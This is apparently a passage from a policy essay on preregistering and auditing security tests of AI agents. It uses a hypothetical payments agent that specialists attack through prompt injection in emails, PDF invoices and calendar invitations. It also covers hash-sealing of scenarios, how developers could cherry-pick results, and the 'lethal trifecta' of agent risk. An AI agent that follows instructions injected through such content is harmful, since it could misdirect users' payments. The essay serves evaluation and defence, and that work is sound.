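*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, gives the most detailed plan for registering AI tests. Evaluators file their goals, methods and planned analysis in a time-stamped repository before collecting data, then explain any departures from the plan in a final report. The entry can be public or private. Hill's *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI* proposes an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov" where organisations would register new products and major updates before release, but they would assess psychological, ethical and societal effects rather than security.

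Other proposals standardise what evaluators report afterwards. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose that each report cover who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. They scored 20 reports on leading AI systems from 0 to 2 on each point. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the developer chose and paid them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a similar standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers. NIST has drafted voluntary practices for planning, running and reporting automated benchmark tests, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

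Few evaluators register their tests yet. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, although Carro and colleagues note that the UK AISI uses it and finds that it speeds up the work. Ordinary reporting is also incomplete. For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers could not compare it with anyone else's.

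### One release, step by step

This register is hypothetical, and no government runs one like it for agent security. The developer of the payments agent is preparing version 5.0, which can also read calendar invitations.

1. On March 1, before testing, the developer files a public entry and receives a number for it. The entry gives the version, with its tools, permissions, memory and safeguards, and lists three surfaces: emails, PDF invoices and calendar invitations. Two outside specialists will attack 60 scenarios, with 50 attempts at each, and may adapt their attacks as they go. The main measure is the share of scenarios in which the agent pays the wrong account at least once with payment approval off. The entry also lists any trial runs so far, as Vaccaro's template for AI experiments requires.
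2. On the same day, the developer seals the sensitive details, including the text of the scenarios. It does this with a hash function, which turns a file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, a file with one comma changed gives a completely different one, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. The developer publishes the string with a timestamp and keeps the file.
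3. On March 10, a bug in the simulated calendar makes five scenarios unusable. The developer amends the entry to 55 scenarios, explains why, and states whether anyone had already seen results from those five. The original entry stays visible.
4. The results are due by April 15, and in any case before the release. The developer reports that attacks succeeded in 8 of 55 scenarios (15%) and in 41 of 2,750 attempts (1.5%).
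5. A regulator receives the sealed file and checks that it produces the published string. The public gets the file later, once the attacks no longer work widely.
6. In July, a fraudster uses a calendar invitation to redirect one of the building firm's payments. The developer adds a notice to the entry, explains whether the specialists had tried anything similar, and registers a new test of its fix.

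Sealing has a precedent. In April 2026, Anthropic published hashes to prove it had found software flaws that it had not yet disclosed, according to VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos*. A project seeking funding on Manifund aims to do the same for claims about AI evaluations, but reports that almost nobody has adopted the idea.

A seal proves only that a file existed on a certain date. The developer could seal several plans and later reveal only the one that suited it, so the register would have to number every seal and require a result for each.

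The developer could also test in secret before registering. Suppose it runs eight secret tests, then registers and runs a ninth. The ninth result will still be 10% on average, so the secret tests don't by themselves make the published figure more favorable. But the developer could cheat by presenting the best earlier result as the ninth. An auditor could catch this from the dates in the developer's logs, but the public could not. The secret tests might also show the developer which attacker is weakest, so that it can register a test with that one. The entry should therefore list earlier trial runs, and readers need to know who the attackers are.

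### Where agents differ from drugs

The developer of a hosted agent may change it every week, whereas a drug stays the same for decades. The developer can't commission two specialists each time, so the rule needs to define which material changes require a new full test, such as a new underlying model, a new tool or permission, or a weaker safeguard. For smaller updates, the developer could rerun a fixed automated test and register a full test if the attack success rate was more than a fifth higher than for the last fully tested version. If each update were compared only with the previous one, ten updates that each raised the rate by a tenth would multiply it by 2.6 without requiring a full test.

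A trigger this sensitive would often go off by chance. If about 41 of 2,750 attacks succeed, repeating the test on an unchanged agent would give a success rate at least a fifth higher roughly one time in six. A larger automated test would help, but fixed tests soon become outdated. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that audit findings should lapse when the conditions behind them change, but acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on what should trigger a new certification. Making results expire after, say, six months would at least limit how long a developer could rely on them.

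Another difficulty is that tests are cheap, so a developer may run thousands while building an agent, and registering them all would bury the important ones. Carro and colleagues suggest separating the tests used to guide development from those used to evaluate the final product. Developers could log the development tests privately and register one main test per release. Lawmakers could also borrow the medical journals' approach and forbid developers to advertise a security result unless they had registered the test in advance. A developer could still relabel a final test with embarrassing results as a development test, and only someone with access to its logs would know.

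Skilled attackers also can't plan all their work. A specialist who notices that the agent trusts forwarded emails will drop the plan and pursue that, and the developer should want them to. Carro and colleagues accept that their protocol suits neither purely exploratory work nor very short timelines. For such work, the developer could register the effort instead of the attacks, such as two specialists with ten working days each and full access to the agent, along with a definition of a serious failure. It would then report how many serious failures they found and register a planned test of the fixes. However, the register wouldn't show whether the ten days were a novice's or an expert's. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* raises a related problem, that a failed attempt provides almost no evidence unless the reader trusts the people who made it.

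Finally, unlike the diseases studied in clinical trials, fraudsters can adapt to what they read in the register. Sealing the scenarios hides the attacks themselves from fraudsters, but it also prevents outside researchers from judging whether the scenarios were any good. Results also go out of date even if the agent stays the same, because attackers learn, so a 1.5% success rate measured in April reflects only what attackers could do then. Repeating the test with fresh attackers every few months would address this but cost more each year than the original test did.

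### Four designs compared

A government could require less than this register, or more.

| Design | Selective publication | Risk to security | Cost | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public results only | Weak protection, since nobody outside knows how many tests took place | Low, if developers withhold working attacks | Lowest | A regulator can see that a result exists, but not whether others do |
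| Registration plus results | Good protection for registered tests, none for secret ones | Low, if developers seal the details | A little higher | Software can find overdue results, and readers can spot changed measures |
| Confidential filing | The regulator may notice missing tests, but buyers can't | Little from publication, though thieves may target the regulator's files | Moderate, mostly for expert staff | Depends on the regulator's staff and willingness to act |
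| Independent audit with a public opinion | Good protection, if the auditor can search the logs | Low, if the auditor keeps the details safe | Highest | Depends on the auditor's access and independence |

Some researchers doubt that registration adds much. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) compares selective reporting to taking 100 pregnancy tests and announcing only the positive one, but argues that openness at publication is enough to expose the practice. This could work in a field where researchers routinely share all their data, but a developer with something to hide can leave tests out of the file it shares, and without a register nobody would know to ask for them. *Reproducibility* (2025) supports mandatory registration in AI research but notes that it can make projects longer and more stressful.

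Confidential filing would leave buyers as poorly informed as doctors were about the antidepressant trials, so it makes sense mainly for working attacks.

A fairly thorough audit can uncover more than a register can. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and largely accept what the company tells them. At the next, they spend months gathering their own evidence and can detect "cherry-picking of favorable evaluation results". Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that the lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and the next $1 million or more. Their figures are for audits of leading AI companies that cover many kinds of risk, so an audit of a single agent's security tests should be cheaper. But by their estimate, only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of the most advanced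 AI, which is far too few to examine every agent on sale.

Auditors also have an interest in pleasing whoever hires them. Brundage and colleagues warn that companies which choose and pay their own auditors may get uncritical approval, and suggest that insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay instead. Even advice about auditing can come from people who would profit from it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked specifications for top-level attack testing as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security. The paper discloses that three of its authors, including Gekker, work for a company that sells such testing.

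Requiring developers to register their tests and report the results seems the best basic rule, because it makes best-of-eight reporting much harder and costs little more than the tests themselves. Random audits could deter developers from hiding or backdating tests. Auditing one entry in twenty at $400,000 per audit would cost an average of $20,000 per entry. The auditor could publish a short opinion on whether the developer had registered its tests honestly and whether its redactions were reasonable. METR has done something like this review of redactions for Anthropic, by reading an unredacted document and commenting publicly on what the company had removed.

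### Who should register

Several companies can be responsible for one agent. Suppose an accountancy chain offers the payments agent to 2,000 clients, including the building firm. The chain gets the agent from its developer, which rents the model from another company. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from a group of leading AI companies, treats security as a shared responsibility and recommends tailoring guidance to the parts each company controls. That is sensible for guidance, but if companies shared a duty to publish in the same way, each could assume that another had tested the parts together.

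The agent developer should therefore have to register a test of the complete product, since the developer chooses the tools and permissions and can test everything together. The model's maker would register its prompt injection tests, with and without its safeguards, and tell developers about changes. Each agent's entry would cite the entry for its model, so the register could flag every agent built on that model when the maker reported a change. This would work less well for models that anyone can download, because the maker may not know who uses them.

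The developer also relies on things it can't check, such as the model maker's filter against hidden instructions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulation require AI developers to identify and justify the main assumptions behind their evaluations. Under such a rule, the agent's entry would have to state that its results assume the filter is on. If the model maker later switched it off, everyone could see that the old results no longer applied.

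The accountancy chain would have no duty as long as it used the agent within the limits the developer had tested. If it connected a new payment system or removed the approval step for all 2,000 clients, it would have created a different product and should register its own test. Platforms such as HubSpot's Breeze are harder to fit into this scheme, because each customer builds a different agent. The platform could test a few typical agents and one with the broadest permissions it allows. That last agent would probably do badly, which might persuade the platform to allow fewer permissions.

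A business that sets up an agent only for its own use should probably be exempt, because it would bear most of the loss if the agent failed. Its suppliers and clients could suffer too, though.

### Where to set the threshold

The thresholds in current state laws would leave out the payments agent's developer, so the agent's capabilities are a better starting point. The Frontier Model Forum highlights what security specialists call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The payments agent has all three. A tool that only summarises public web pages has no private data to leak, so the rule could exempt it.

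However, almost any email assistant would qualify, including one a student built over a weekend. The smallest developers could run a free public test and file a one-page entry, while only larger ones would have to hire outside testers or pay for an audit.

One way to choose the dividing line is to cap the share of annual revenue a developer must spend on an assessment. With a 1% cap, a $150,000 outside assessment would put the line at $15 million in annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues' lowest level of audit would put it at $30 million to $60 million, and the next level at $100 million or more. These thresholds are all far below the $500 million in California's and New York's laws, though the 1% is arbitrary and frequent retesting would raise them.

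Revenue is also a poor guide to potential harm, since two people could run a free agent with a million users. The stricter duties should also apply above a certain number of users or a certain value of payments, whatever the developer earns. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting the authorities change thresholds over time, because a measure that works now may not work in a year. If automated attackers make good tests much cheaper, for example, a regulator could extend the stricter duties to smaller developers.
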